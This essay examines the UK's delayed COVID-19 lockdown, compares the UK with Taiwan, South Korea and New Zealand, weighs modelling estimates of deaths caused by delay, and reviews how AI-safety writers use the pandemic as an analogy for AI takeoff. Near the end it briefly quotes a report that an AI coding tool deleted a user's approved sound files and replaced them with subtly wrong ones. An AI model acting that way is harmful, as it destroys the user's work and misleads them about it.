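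Poor data was the governments' strongest excuse for waiting. Testing had concentrated on people with links to affected countries, so it was bad at finding other cases. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, a summary by lawyers for bereaved families, quotes the inquiry's finding that a failure to assume that people without symptoms could pass on the virus helped to hide its spread. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, accepts that ministers had to decide without a full picture, and in February they could not have known how many people had the virus. But they knew how few people they could test, and she blames the governments for not acting once it had become clear that the testing and tracing system was inadequate for a pandemic.

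According to the BBC, the inquiry found that Whitty also "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment" and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic, which it did on 11 March. The inquiry called this "the wrong approach", given how far the virus had already spread in Britain.

### Three governments that moved sooner

On 31 December 2019, the day Taiwan learned of the outbreak, its health officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to examine passengers. According to *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020), the government activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before it confirmed its first case, and took at least 124 measures in about five weeks. It restricted entry from China, banned the export of masks and then rationed them. It also linked travel records to the national health insurance database so that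 doctors could see whether a patient had recently been abroad. People in quarantine had to stay at home for 14 days while the authorities tracked their phones.

South Korea started screening travellers from Wuhan on 3 January and confirmed its first case on 20 January. A week later, when the country had only four known cases, officials met test manufacturers and promised them rapid approval. The regulator approved the first test on 4 February. Two weeks after that, a large outbreak began in a religious congregation in Daegu, and by the end of February the country was reporting about 900 new cases a day. *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions* (Dighe et al., 2020) concludes that South Korea controlled the outbreak quickly with milder national measures than Europe's. However, schools stayed shut and many people chose to stay at home.

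New Zealand moved later. It barred foreign travellers coming from China on 3 February, made all arrivals isolate from 16 March and closed its border to most non-residents on the 19th. Its national lockdown began late on 25 March, two days after Johnson's broadcast but at a far earlier stage of its epidemic. New Zealand then had about 200 known cases and no deaths, while Britain had more than 6,000 known cases and over 300 deaths. Baker, Wilson and Anglemyer (2020), in *Successful Elimination of Covid-19 Transmission in New Zealand*, explain that the government began with its flu plan and switched to eliminating the virus when it realized it could not test and trace fast enough to contain an outbreak.

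| | What was ready | Stay-at-home order in spring 2020 | Reported deaths by the end of 2020 | Economy in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taiwan** | Command centre, quarantine powers, linked health records | None | 7 | Grew about 3% |
| **South Korea** | Fast approval of tests, legal powers to trace contacts | None | About 900 | Shrank about 1% |
| **New Zealand** | A flu plan and limited contact tracing | Just under five weeks | 25 | Shrank 1–3%, depending on the estimate |
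| **United Kingdom** | A flu plan and limited testing | From 23 March, eased from mid-May | More than 70,000 | Shrank about 10% |

The economic figures reflect more than the cost of the measures. For example, Taiwan gained from a worldwide rush to buy electronics, and the way Britain's statisticians counted lost schooling and medical care made its fall in output look larger than some other countries'. But the table shows no sign that keeping deaths low caused unusually deep recessions under these three governments.

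The measures also reduced people's privacy and freedom. South Korean authorities used card payments and phone records to trace contacts, and published patients' movements in enough detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them. A New Zealand court later ruled that the first nine days of the country's lockdown had been justified but unlawful, because the government had not yet given the order a proper legal basis. New Zealand also kept its border largely closed for about two years and rationed places in quarantine hotels, which stranded many citizens abroad. A royal commission reported in 2024 that eliminating the virus had worked, but that some later restrictions went on too long.

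New Zealand acted early, but its lockdown was at least as strict as Britain's, which complicates the argument that acting early avoids harsh measures. Early action did make the lockdown short, and most people then lived without domestic restrictions for much of the following year.

Britain would also have found it harder to copy these countries than the dates suggest. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands with few points of entry, and South Korea's only land border is closed. *Establishment and lineage dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in the UK* (du Plessis et al., 2021) used the virus's genes to trace more than a thousand separate introductions into Britain, mostly from Spain, France and Italy. Officials who boarded flights from Wuhan would have missed nearly all of them. Expanding testing, as South Korea did, would have helped however the virus arrived.

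### SARS, MERS and the memory of 2009

Taiwan and South Korea had both changed their laws and institutions after earlier outbreaks. In 2003, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by another coronavirus, killed dozens of people in Taiwan. The authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with more than a thousand people inside, and the disease kept spreading among them. The next year, the government set up the command centre system it used in 2020. In 2015, a single traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38. The outbreak exposed how slowly the country could test. Parliament and regulators then created an emergency approval process for tests and broadened contact-tracing powers.

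It is harder to show that these memories made officials or the public quicker to become alarmed. People in both countries wore masks early and accepted intrusive tracing. SARS and MERS are a natural explanation, but other causes are possible, including Taiwanese distrust of official Chinese statements. Experience of SARS also did not guarantee a low death toll. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, yet Canada reported more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. New Zealand, which SARS had barely affected, had a far lower COVID-19 death rate.

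Britain had tried to learn from other countries' outbreaks. In 2016 health officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice, and their report called for a briefing paper on what South Korea's experience with MERS meant for the UK. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) examines the exercises of those years, and its section on what came of them is titled "A lack of action".

Britain's last pandemic before COVID-19 was the 2009 swine flu, which proved milder than officials had feared. European governments had bought far more vaccine than they used. France, for example, ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and needlessly frightening people. Some critics suspected that drug companies had influenced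 the decision to declare a pandemic. In 2011 the WHO's own review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticized the organization for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret. Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 program, chaired the review.

An official review in Britain called the country's response to the 2009 flu pandemic proportionate. The 2011 flu strategy drew on that review and made proportionality one of its principles. SPI-B, one of the government's advisory bodies in 2020, grew out of a group that had advised it in 2009. So the experience of 2009 shaped the plans and advisory bodies of 2020, but that does not show that anyone delayed for fear of overreacting again.

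The most direct evidence that the mild 2009 pandemic affected judgement comes from Cummings, who told a parliamentary committee in May 2021 that Johnson had regarded the virus in February as a scare story and called it "the new swine flu". If this is accurate, Johnson was using the 2009 pandemic as a guide to the new one. But by the time he testified, Cummings had become a bitter critic of Johnson. The inquiry attributes the lost month to Johnson's excessive optimism, his other priorities and the false assurances he received, which could account for it even if nobody had been thinking about 2009.

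Some commentators have similarly suggested that the accusations of 2010 made the WHO wary of calling COVID-19 a pandemic, which it did not do until 11 March. This explanation is conjecture. If it is right, the WHO's wariness mattered in London, because it is documented that Whitty was waiting for the WHO to use the word before giving up on containment. In any case, the WHO had already issued its highest formal alert, an emergency declaration, on 30 January, and most governments did not respond with any urgency.

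## How many deaths delay caused, and how firm the estimates are

Estimates of what late action cost in 2020 rest on simple arithmetic. If infections double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by

2^(*d*/*T*)

If an epidemic doubles every three days, a week's delay makes it about 5 times larger. This holds while growth is steady and most people can still catch the virus. If the whole response comes late but works as well as it would have earlier, infections and deaths both stay larger by the same factor as the epidemic declines.

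The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, *T*. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before governments intervened, with national figures between 2.2 and 4.3 days. A week's delay multiplies infections by 9 if they double every 2.2 days, and by 3 if they double every 4.3 days. Most early publications had put the doubling time at five to seven days, and at six days a week's delay seems to multiply infections by only 2.2.

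Officials can miss many infections and still estimate the doubling time accurately if they detect a constant share, because detected cases then double as fast as total infections. R is a poorer guide to urgency. Pellis and colleagues calculated that a doubling time of just under three days is compatible with an R from 2 to 5, depending mainly on how much people transmit the virus before they have symptoms.

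Governments also saw the growth late. A measure's effect typically took at least nine days to appear in confirmed cases. After the British government asked people with symptoms to stay at home, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for that long, rising about eightfold.

*Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* (Jamison, Bundy and colleagues, 2021) allows 18 days from infection to death, with five days before symptoms appear and thirteen after. If a disease kills 1% of the people it infects and ten people die of it today, then about 1,000 people caught it on the day 18 days ago. If daily infections have doubled every three days since, 64,000 people are catching it today, and about 640 of them will die whatever the government does about transmission tomorrow.

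### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry took its best-known number from one study, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The study modelled the spread of the virus in each of England's seven NHS regions. It divided people by age and by whether they were susceptible, newly infected, infectious or recovered, and it modelled care homes and hospitals separately.

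The team, mostly at Imperial College London, then searched for the transmission rates and death risks that best reproduced the records up to 2 December 2020, including deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, virus tests, surveys of social contacts and antibodies in donated blood. The records of 17,702 hospital patients showed how long people of different ages stayed and how likely they were to die. Using many kinds of data makes a flaw in any one of them less likely to distort the result. The best fit put R at 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown.

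They then ran the fitted model with other lockdown dates.

| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The first two totals differ by 23,000, which matches the inquiry's finding that a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented about that many deaths by 1 July, nearly half the total. The British Medical Association reports this finding in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*.

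With the actual toll held at 48,600, an earlier lockdown would have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies within this interval, but the interval does not account for the possibility that they are wrong.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that in February 2026 two academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. Connah, the inquiry's secretary, had answered a similar complaint from the statistics regulator by pointing out that Hallett based her conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives on all the evidence, not just this model. That is a reasonable defence of "many thousands", but it does not justify giving the figure of 23,000 without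 a range.

Under the delay formula, these totals imply doubling times longer than three days. A week's delay that raises deaths from 25,600 to 48,600 implies a doubling time of about 7.6 days. Another week's delay, which raises them to 132,800, implies about 4.8 days.

One likely reason is that the advice and closures of the preceding week had already slowed growth somewhat, so an earlier lockdown would have replaced a week in which growth was already slower. Another is that care home residents accounted for 28% of deaths, and lockdown did less to protect them. Their modelled risk of infection kept rising after 23 March and peaked on dates ranging from 31 March in London to 20 April in the East of England.

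A rough calculation shows how much the second reason could matter. If a fixed number of deaths would have occurred whichever of the three dates the government chose, and the rest followed the formula, the totals fit about 17,000 unavoidable deaths and a doubling time of 3.7 days for the remainder. The intervals are too wide to take this split literally, but the totals are compatible with the fast growth that Pellis and colleagues measured.

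The effect of delay on deaths also varied within England. The epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than elsewhere, so regions were at different stages when national measures began. Knock and colleagues estimated that another week's delay would have raised deaths by 117% in London and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, where the epidemic was at an earlier stage. According to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, another modelling study, short measures that begin everywhere on the same day can come too early in some places and too late in others.

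### Other estimates

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used a much simpler method, because complex epidemic models depend on poorly known quantities. They estimated the daily growth rate in three periods from confirmed cases among hospital patients and health workers in England. Cases rose by about 21% a day at first, rose by about 6% a day after social distancing took effect, and fell by about 4% a day after the lockdown took effect.

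They then moved both the distancing advice and the lockdown a week earlier, which removed a week of 21% growth. Deaths by 1 June fell by 34,000, from about 46,000 to 12,000. Moving both two weeks earlier prevented 43,000 deaths. Knock and colleagues probably got a smaller number because a lockdown on 16 March would have replaced a week in which people were already distancing. However, they don't specify in the main text of their article how their model treated the advice issued that day.

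The 34,000 estimate is uncertain because Arnold and colleagues calculated it by multiplying confirmed cases by a fixed ratio of deaths to cases, and because it includes care home deaths, which an earlier lockdown might not have prevented to the same extent. They have more confidence in their estimate of about 21,000 fewer deaths in hospitals alone.

They also found that the lockdown could have brought daily cases down to the same level in 35 days instead of 69. Cases grew much faster than they fell, so each day of 21% growth took about five days of 4% decline to undo. In general, a delay of *d* days adds about *d* × *h*/*T* days of lockdown, where *T* is the time infections take to double before the lockdown and *h* is the time they take to halve once the lockdown is working. In Spain, where the estimates below put *T* at 2.55 days and *h* at about 9, a week's delay would add about 25 days.

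Italy locked down on 9 March 2020. *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* (Palladino, Bollon and colleagues, 2020) compared the trend in new cases before and after the lockdown took effect, assuming a two-week lag. It estimated that locking down on 2 March would have prevented 12,800 deaths by 3 May, or 44% of the total, with an interval of 38% to 50%, and would have cut the peak number of intensive care patients from about 4,100 to 2,300. The estimate excludes deaths that better care in less crowded hospitals might have prevented, so the true number could be larger.

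Pei, Kandula and Shaman estimated in a 2020 preprint, according to Arnold and colleagues, that acting a week earlier in the United States would have prevented 54% of reported deaths by 3 May, and that acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89%. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* simulated strict restrictions in Germany beginning five days earlier or later. According to the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, the shift changed the cumulative number of cases at least threefold.

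| Study | Country | Deaths prevented by acting a week earlier | Doubling time this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | England | 23,000 (47%) | 7.6 days |
| Arnold and colleagues | England | 34,000 (74%) | 3.6 days |
| Palladino and colleagues | Italy | 12,800 (44%) | 8.3 days |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman | United States | 54% of reported deaths | 6.2 days |

All four teams found that a week mattered a great deal, but each attributed the slowdown to government measures and assumed that earlier measures would have slowed the virus sooner. If something else slowed it, they could all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

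### Were infections already falling?

In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, the statistician Simon Wood (2020) used daily deaths and the range of times from infection to death to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. He concluded that fatal infections in the UK were already declining before the full lockdown on 24 March, and that they began to decline only a day or two later in Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home.

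Wood assumed little about how the virus spreads, and he got the same result from an influential Imperial College model after relaxing its assumptions about R. He found similar patterns before the next two English lockdowns, and says that later data from the main infection surveys support his findings.

Infections can fall briefly and soon start rising again if R drops sharply but stays above 1. In the published version of *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood rejects this explanation for the decline. He estimated R from the reconstructed infections using a simple epidemic model, which assumed that people become infectious after three days on average and stay infectious for five. He concluded that the decline would probably have continued without a full lockdown.

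Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, independently rebuilt the model behind the 23,000 figure. They challenged its conclusions that only full lockdowns had brought R below 1 and that R was still far above 1 in every region just before the first lockdown. Even the model's simplest version tracks 684 groups of people in each region, and they argue that so much detail adds assumptions that are hard to check. Knock and colleagues let the transmission rate change direction only on the dates of major policy changes. This assumption is especially important to the dispute because the model is then less able to detect a decline that began between those dates for other reasons.

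The timing of the peak gives Wood some support. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April 2020, earlier than policymakers expected. If deaths peaked on 10 April, a lag of 18 days between infection and death puts the peak in infections on 23 March, the day of Johnson's broadcast. A lag of 21 days puts it on 20 March, before the lockdown, and a lag of 15 days puts it on 26 March, after it. The true lag is probably longer than 18 days, because records collected while an epidemic is growing tend to miss the patients who take longest to die.

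However, Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases were still rising by about 6% a day until some point between 3 and 7 April, ten to fourteen days after the lockdown began. Given the usual lag between infection and testing, infections were probably still growing slowly when the lockdown started. Knock and colleagues note that other British studies also found that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. In the autumn, local restrictions slowed the virus in most regions but were not enough to reverse its growth.

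The results of Wood and of Arnold and colleagues are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both imply that growth had slowed greatly by 23 March, and they differ on whether infections were falling or still rising a little. Knock and colleagues are much further from Wood, because in their model the virus was still spreading fast just before the lockdown. Resolving the dispute would settle whether the legal order was necessary, but it matters much less to whether delay caused deaths, because the formula applies to whatever stopped the growth. If the advice and closures of 16 to 20 March stopped it, then introducing them a week earlier could have saved as many lives as Arnold and colleagues estimate. Wood's result is a bigger problem for the estimate of 23,000, because a lockdown on 16 March would have saved fewer lives if infections were about to fall anyway.

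### Fear and official orders

Earlier advice would have saved those lives only if people had followed it earlier. Many may have changed their behaviour because they saw people dying, in which case earlier government announcements would have had less effect.

Jamison and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an early drop in mobility from that of government closures in 13 Western European countries. They used anonymized phone data to find when visits to workplaces, stations, shops and restaurants fell below normal and stayed there. They compared the growth in deaths 16 to 20 days after that drop with the growth after governments ordered closures. The early drop in mobility reduced the daily growth in deaths by 9.2 percentage points, and government closures reduced it by 14.0. If deaths had been rising by 20% a day, the early drop alone would have lengthened their doubling time from just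 under four days to almost seven.

The team found that closing non-essential workplaces and cancelling public events were among the individual policies with the largest effects. Stay-at-home rules and school closures had small effects that could have been due to chance.

The study counts a change as voluntary if no regulation required it. In Britain, mobility began to fall on 12 March, the day the government asked people with symptoms to stay at home, and ministers issued much stronger advice before the legal order. Some of the change the study calls voluntary was therefore people following official advice. European governments also introduced many measures within days of each other, so estimates of any single measure's effect are fragile.

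Spain had a similar early change. Steinegger, Granell and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, found that travel began falling around 10 March, five days before the national lockdown. It fell most in the provinces with the most cases, as it would if people were reacting to danger. The researchers estimated that 45,400 people would have died in the first wave without this early response, compared with the 27,800 deaths Spain reported.

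But Madrid and part of the Basque Country closed their schools on the same day that travel began to fall, so the researchers could not separate the effect of fear from that of regional measures. They also warn against concluding that lockdowns were ineffective. R began to decline on about 10 March but fell below 1 only around the time the lockdown took effect on 15 March. They calculate that starting the entire response 2.5 days later or earlier would have doubled or halved infections.

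A model that leaves out how people react to danger probably overstates both the deaths a later lockdown would have added and the deaths an earlier one would have prevented. Knock and colleagues' estimate of 132,800 deaths with a later lockdown holds only if people would have carried on as before while deaths rose far above the actual level. With an earlier lockdown, fewer deaths might have made people less careful. But fear cannot replace early action, because people who respond to deaths are reacting to infections that happened about 18 days before.

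*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* (Medline, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect of timing as generally modest across 43 American states and 41 countries. In the states, each extra day between the first reported case and the order was associated with daily cases taking 1.1 days longer to peak and deaths 1.0 day longer. The tenth of states that acted latest were an exception, with deaths peaking about 38 days later than in the other states.

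The study measured the time to the peak, not the number of deaths, so these results do not show that delay caused few deaths. If an epidemic doubles every three days, postponing its peak by one day raises that peak by 26%. The finding that each day of delay postponed the peak by about a day is therefore roughly what the delay formula predicts. The comparison also leaves out other measures and differences in how well people obeyed the orders.

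### Later waves and the price of restrictions

An early lockdown may only postpone deaths. The spiked opinion piece *The Covid inquiry is pushing pro-lockdown myths* (2023) cites Czechia, which locked down on 16 March 2020 with few cases. People in Prague celebrated the defeat of the virus that summer, but it returned in October, and the country eventually recorded more than 43,000 deaths. The example is a good warning that containing one wave gives no lasting protection, but the later deaths also reflect decisions made in the autumn and winter, so they are poor evidence about the timing of the first lockdown.

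Knock and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier lockdown in England could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune. They suggest the government could have avoided this by also starting its autumn measures earlier. Immunity was still limited at the end of 2020, when about 8% to 22% of people had been infected, depending on the region. But they estimate that without immunity from the first wave, R during the second lockdown would have been 1.05 instead of 0.88.

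The 23,000 is therefore the number of deaths prevented up to 1 July, and some of the people saved might have died the following winter. But delaying infections was still valuable. The share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave, partly because doctors had learned to treat the disease better. If an earlier lockdown had merely delayed every infection until after that improvement, about a fifth of the deaths would still have been avoided. People who escaped infection until 2021 could also be vaccinated.

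Jamison and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.2 billion children were out of school under restrictions in May and June 2020, and hundreds of millions of adults had to stop working. They argue that government orders caused only part of the economic loss, because people already staying at home would have spent and worked less anyway.

Most European governments eventually imposed severe restrictions, so their choice was mainly about when to impose them. Knock and colleagues' results suggest that the first days of a lockdown save far more lives than the last. They estimated that starting England's first lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths, while ending it two weeks later would have prevented 8,300 by December, or about 4,000 per extra week. Ending it two weeks earlier would have caused about 9,400 more deaths, though the interval around that estimate includes zero.

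van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, made a similar comparison with the total amount of restriction held constant. They simulated three policies using a model of the epidemic in British Columbia. All three began and ended with the same number of infected people.

| Policy | Cumulative case count |
|---|---|
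| Strict first, relaxed later | 34,821 |
| Steady throughout | 48,516 |
| Relaxed first, strict later | 95,174 |

Under these assumptions, acting late nearly tripled the number of cases without reducing the burden of restrictions. But this comparison, like the lockdown estimates, starts with a real epidemic, so it does not measure the harm of closing schools and businesses in response to a threat that never arrives.

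### Why fast growth is easy to miss

Someone who extends a trend by eye can be badly wrong even when the figures are accurate. Suppose cases rise from 100 to 200 in three days and to 400 in the next three. A person who expects another 200 every three days would predict 1,400 cases on day 21, but if cases keep doubling, there will be 12,800.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that politicians and the public may have underestimated exponential growth. They cite *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), which reports experiments from late March 2020. Americans tended to think the virus was spreading in a more linear way than it was. Participants who were warned about this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and became more willing to support social distancing.

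The experiments tested members of the public, so they cannot show that the same mistake delayed ministers. British advisers understood exponential growth but overestimated how much time was left because they had the wrong doubling time, *T*.

Faster measurement could have helped with both problems. Van Heusden and colleagues simulated a government that adjusts restrictions by a fixed rule whenever cases move away from a target, starting from 100 infected people. When the government relied on public testing with a two-day delay instead of hospital figures with a 14-day delay, cumulative cases were 80% lower and the total amount of restriction was 6.7% lower.

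Part of the gain came from adjusting restrictions more strongly, which a government can do without overshooting when its data are recent. With old data, it has to adjust cautiously because it cannot yet see the effects of its last change. Reviewing the restrictions weekly or every two weeks worked about as well as reviewing them daily, but reviewing them every four weeks made cases swing up and down.

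The rule also worked when much about the virus was uncertain. In 400 simulations, R ranged from about 1 to 5 and the delay before hospital admission ranged from 4 to 28 days. With a fixed policy, 40% of the runs exceeded 13,500 infections. When the government adjusted restrictions every two weeks, infections stayed below 550 in every run after the first two months.

Real governments would do worse than the simulated one, which applies the rule without delay or dispute and can always stop the virus by making restrictions severe enough. Testing can also slow down when it is most needed. As Spain's first wave grew, the delay between infection and report rose from 12 days to 16, probably because laboratories were overloaded.

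## How the two episodes have been used in arguments about AI

Writers on AI safety began drawing lessons from COVID-19 during its first wave, and most treated it as a warning against acting too late. The swine flu program would support a warning against acting too early, but it hardly appears in the debate.

### Krakovna's comparison with a slow takeoff

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020), Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, asked whether the world would cope better with advanced AI if it arrived gradually. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with a faster takeoff, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling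 takes about 23 years.

Krakovna argued that COVID-19 gave the world's institutions chances to learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious, and that most of them did not take those chances. A slow AI takeoff sounds reassuring because it could offer the same chances.

In "Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff" (2020), Victoria Krakovna argued that governments' experience with SARS did not prepare them well for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Advanced AI might likewise differ from the weaker systems that institutions had learned to handle. Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Krakovna considered this a bad sign for AI, because these were cheap precautions against a well-known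 danger, and the risks of advanced AI are harder to picture.

Agreement that COVID-19 was a serious threat also came late. People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where people might respond to each advance by deciding that it was not real AI. She concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one, though she called the whole argument "fairly speculative".

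The argument depends on how institutions behave when they have warning and time, not on anything peculiar to viruses. AI shares the social problem she describes, since early action will look like overreaction in both cases. But she judges institutions too uniformly. Taiwan and South Korea rewrote their laws after SARS and MERS and used those laws in 2020. This suggests that countries learn best from disasters they have suffered themselves, which would be little help if the first serious AI disaster is also the worst.

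### Objections and a better comparison

One commenter objected that COVID-19 had created new problems, such as broken supply chains and the first long stay-at-home orders most Americans had experienced, but that the causes of dangerous behaviour in AI would probably stay much the same as systems grew more powerful. Others replied that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, and the commenter conceded the point.

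The same commenter noted that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for COVID-19 but would be quick enough if a takeoff left several years for decisions. The reply is strong, but extra time helps only if people use it, and the British government did little in February 2020. The commenter also acknowledged that AI might never produce the sense of crisis that makes governments decide quickly.

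The commenter also objected that AI safety researchers hope to prevent failures in strong systems by learning from failures in weak ones, so their work should be compared with efforts to stop new diseases from emerging, not with the response once one has spread. Krakovna answered that governments can also work to prevent pandemics, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. The commenter agreed but doubted that such measures could eliminate pandemics.

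Some commenters expected many decisions about AI to fall to different institutions, either technology companies full of specialists, where mistakes might come from internal politics, or a military that took over a project. One predicted that companies would vary as countries had in 2020, with some as cautious as New Zealand. But New Zealand could protect its own people by closing its border, whatever other countries did, whereas a careful AI company cannot protect anyone from a careless competitor.

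Another commenter thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff, because the virus had appeared suddenly and changed everything within months. Someone replied that pandemics were familiar and that experts had warned of another for years. Krakovna then said that the response in 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and that preparedness before 2020 was most relevant to a slow one.

The argument is much stronger if its evidence about a slow takeoff comes from the years in which Britain relied on an untested flu plan and failed to follow up its rehearsal of a MERS outbreak, because those failures cannot be blamed on a shortage of time.

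Krakovna still endorsed the comparison after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. Britain had delayed its response to the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", although they knew by then that timely lockdowns worked better. The world had also taken a long time to agree that masks mattered and that the virus spread through the air. But she thought governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when responding to warnings that resemble earlier ones.

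Her own examples show that a fast response can still come too late. Britain and Canada quickly imposed travel bans in response to Omicron, but the variant was already spreading inside their borders, so the bans did not work.

### Does a clear warning lead to action?

COVID-19 also came up in a dispute about whether people need a "fire alarm" for AI, an unmistakable sign that makes it socially acceptable to act. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck* saw little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster unless something makes the danger common knowledge, citing COVID-19 and the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters. All three are famous failures, and disasters that people quietly prevented are harder to recall.

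Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects society to build up its defences as AI improves. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he accepts that this view assumes a clear warning sign will come before it is too late. The COVID-19 pandemic is not evidence of whether there will be such a warning for AI, but it does show that a clear warning may not be enough, since most governments carried on much as before after the WHO declared an emergency.

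### Lessons from the whole pandemic

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post, draws on the whole pandemic, not just its first months. Its author shares Krakovna's low opinion of governments but is much less alarmed. The post's main rule is that the median outcome usually happens, so forecasters should mostly ignore the best and worst cases. The author concludes that people who work on AI safety are almost certainly too worried about extinction.

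The practical advice differs too. Krakovna thought the outcome would depend on better institutions and large-scale coordination. The later post argues that policy is useless for making advanced AI safe unless governments become far more competent, and it prefers imperfect technical fixes to a search for perfect ones. It also predicts that misinformation and party politics will prevent any reliable consensus. It expects AI to stay in use even if it kills millions, because COVID-19 soon became impossible to eradicate and AI, unlike a virus, also brings benefits.

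A commenter criticized the rule about medians using two hypothetical forecasts. In one, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and most of the remaining probability is split between fairly good and fairly bad futures. In the other, there is a 97% chance that AI kills everyone or does something worse. The median outcome is survivable in the first forecast and catastrophic in the second, so the rule can't be used to determine which forecast is right.

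The post's reassurance depends on how severe the virus was. In England's first wave, about 1% of infected people died, so a country could respond badly and still recover. Had the virus killed 30%, the same mistakes would have led to a much worse median outcome. Nobody knows whether mistakes with advanced AI would be as survivable, and the pandemic provides no evidence on this. The claim that eradication is impossible also depends on the disease. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and health authorities stopped it within months.

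### February 2020 and February 2026

The comparison reached a far larger audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay that has reportedly had more than 80 million views. Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing tools, asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. Three weeks later, he wrote, the world had changed. He thought people were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. Connor Leahy, another AI entrepreneur, made the same comparison in an interview transcribed by CEOInterviews, saying that COVID-19 went from "not a big deal" to shutting down a country in two weeks.

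The essay makes two independent claims. The first is that AI will soon take over most work done on a screen. Shumer repeats a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His own evidence is mostly personal. He says he describes an app he wants to an AI, leaves the computer for four hours, and returns to find the app finished and usually perfect.

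Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that Shumer gives no data for this claim. He points out that the time horizons Shumer cites are for a 50% success rate. He also quotes a user's report that an AI coding tool had deleted all her approved sound files and replaced them with subtly wrong ones. But Marcus agrees that the newest systems can do much more unsupervised, and a programmer he quotes thinks this makes them more dangerous because people relax their guard.

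### AI building AI

The other claim, and the one that bears on a takeoff, is that AI has begun to build its successors. Fortune's abridged version leaves it out, but a blog's extract from the longer essay, *something big is happening* (Shumer, 2026), includes it. OpenAI had described its new model GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", because the team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Shumer also quotes Amodei's estimate that AI may be one or two years from building the next generation on its own. mickmel's *AI is improving itself* reproduces a passage in which Shumer explains that AI companies concentrated on programming first because building AI requires so much code.

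OpenAI's statement supports less than Shumer suggests. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since other software firms were already using AI for similar tasks. A tool can help build its successor without accelerating progress, so evidence of a takeoff would have to show that the help was shortening the time between advances.

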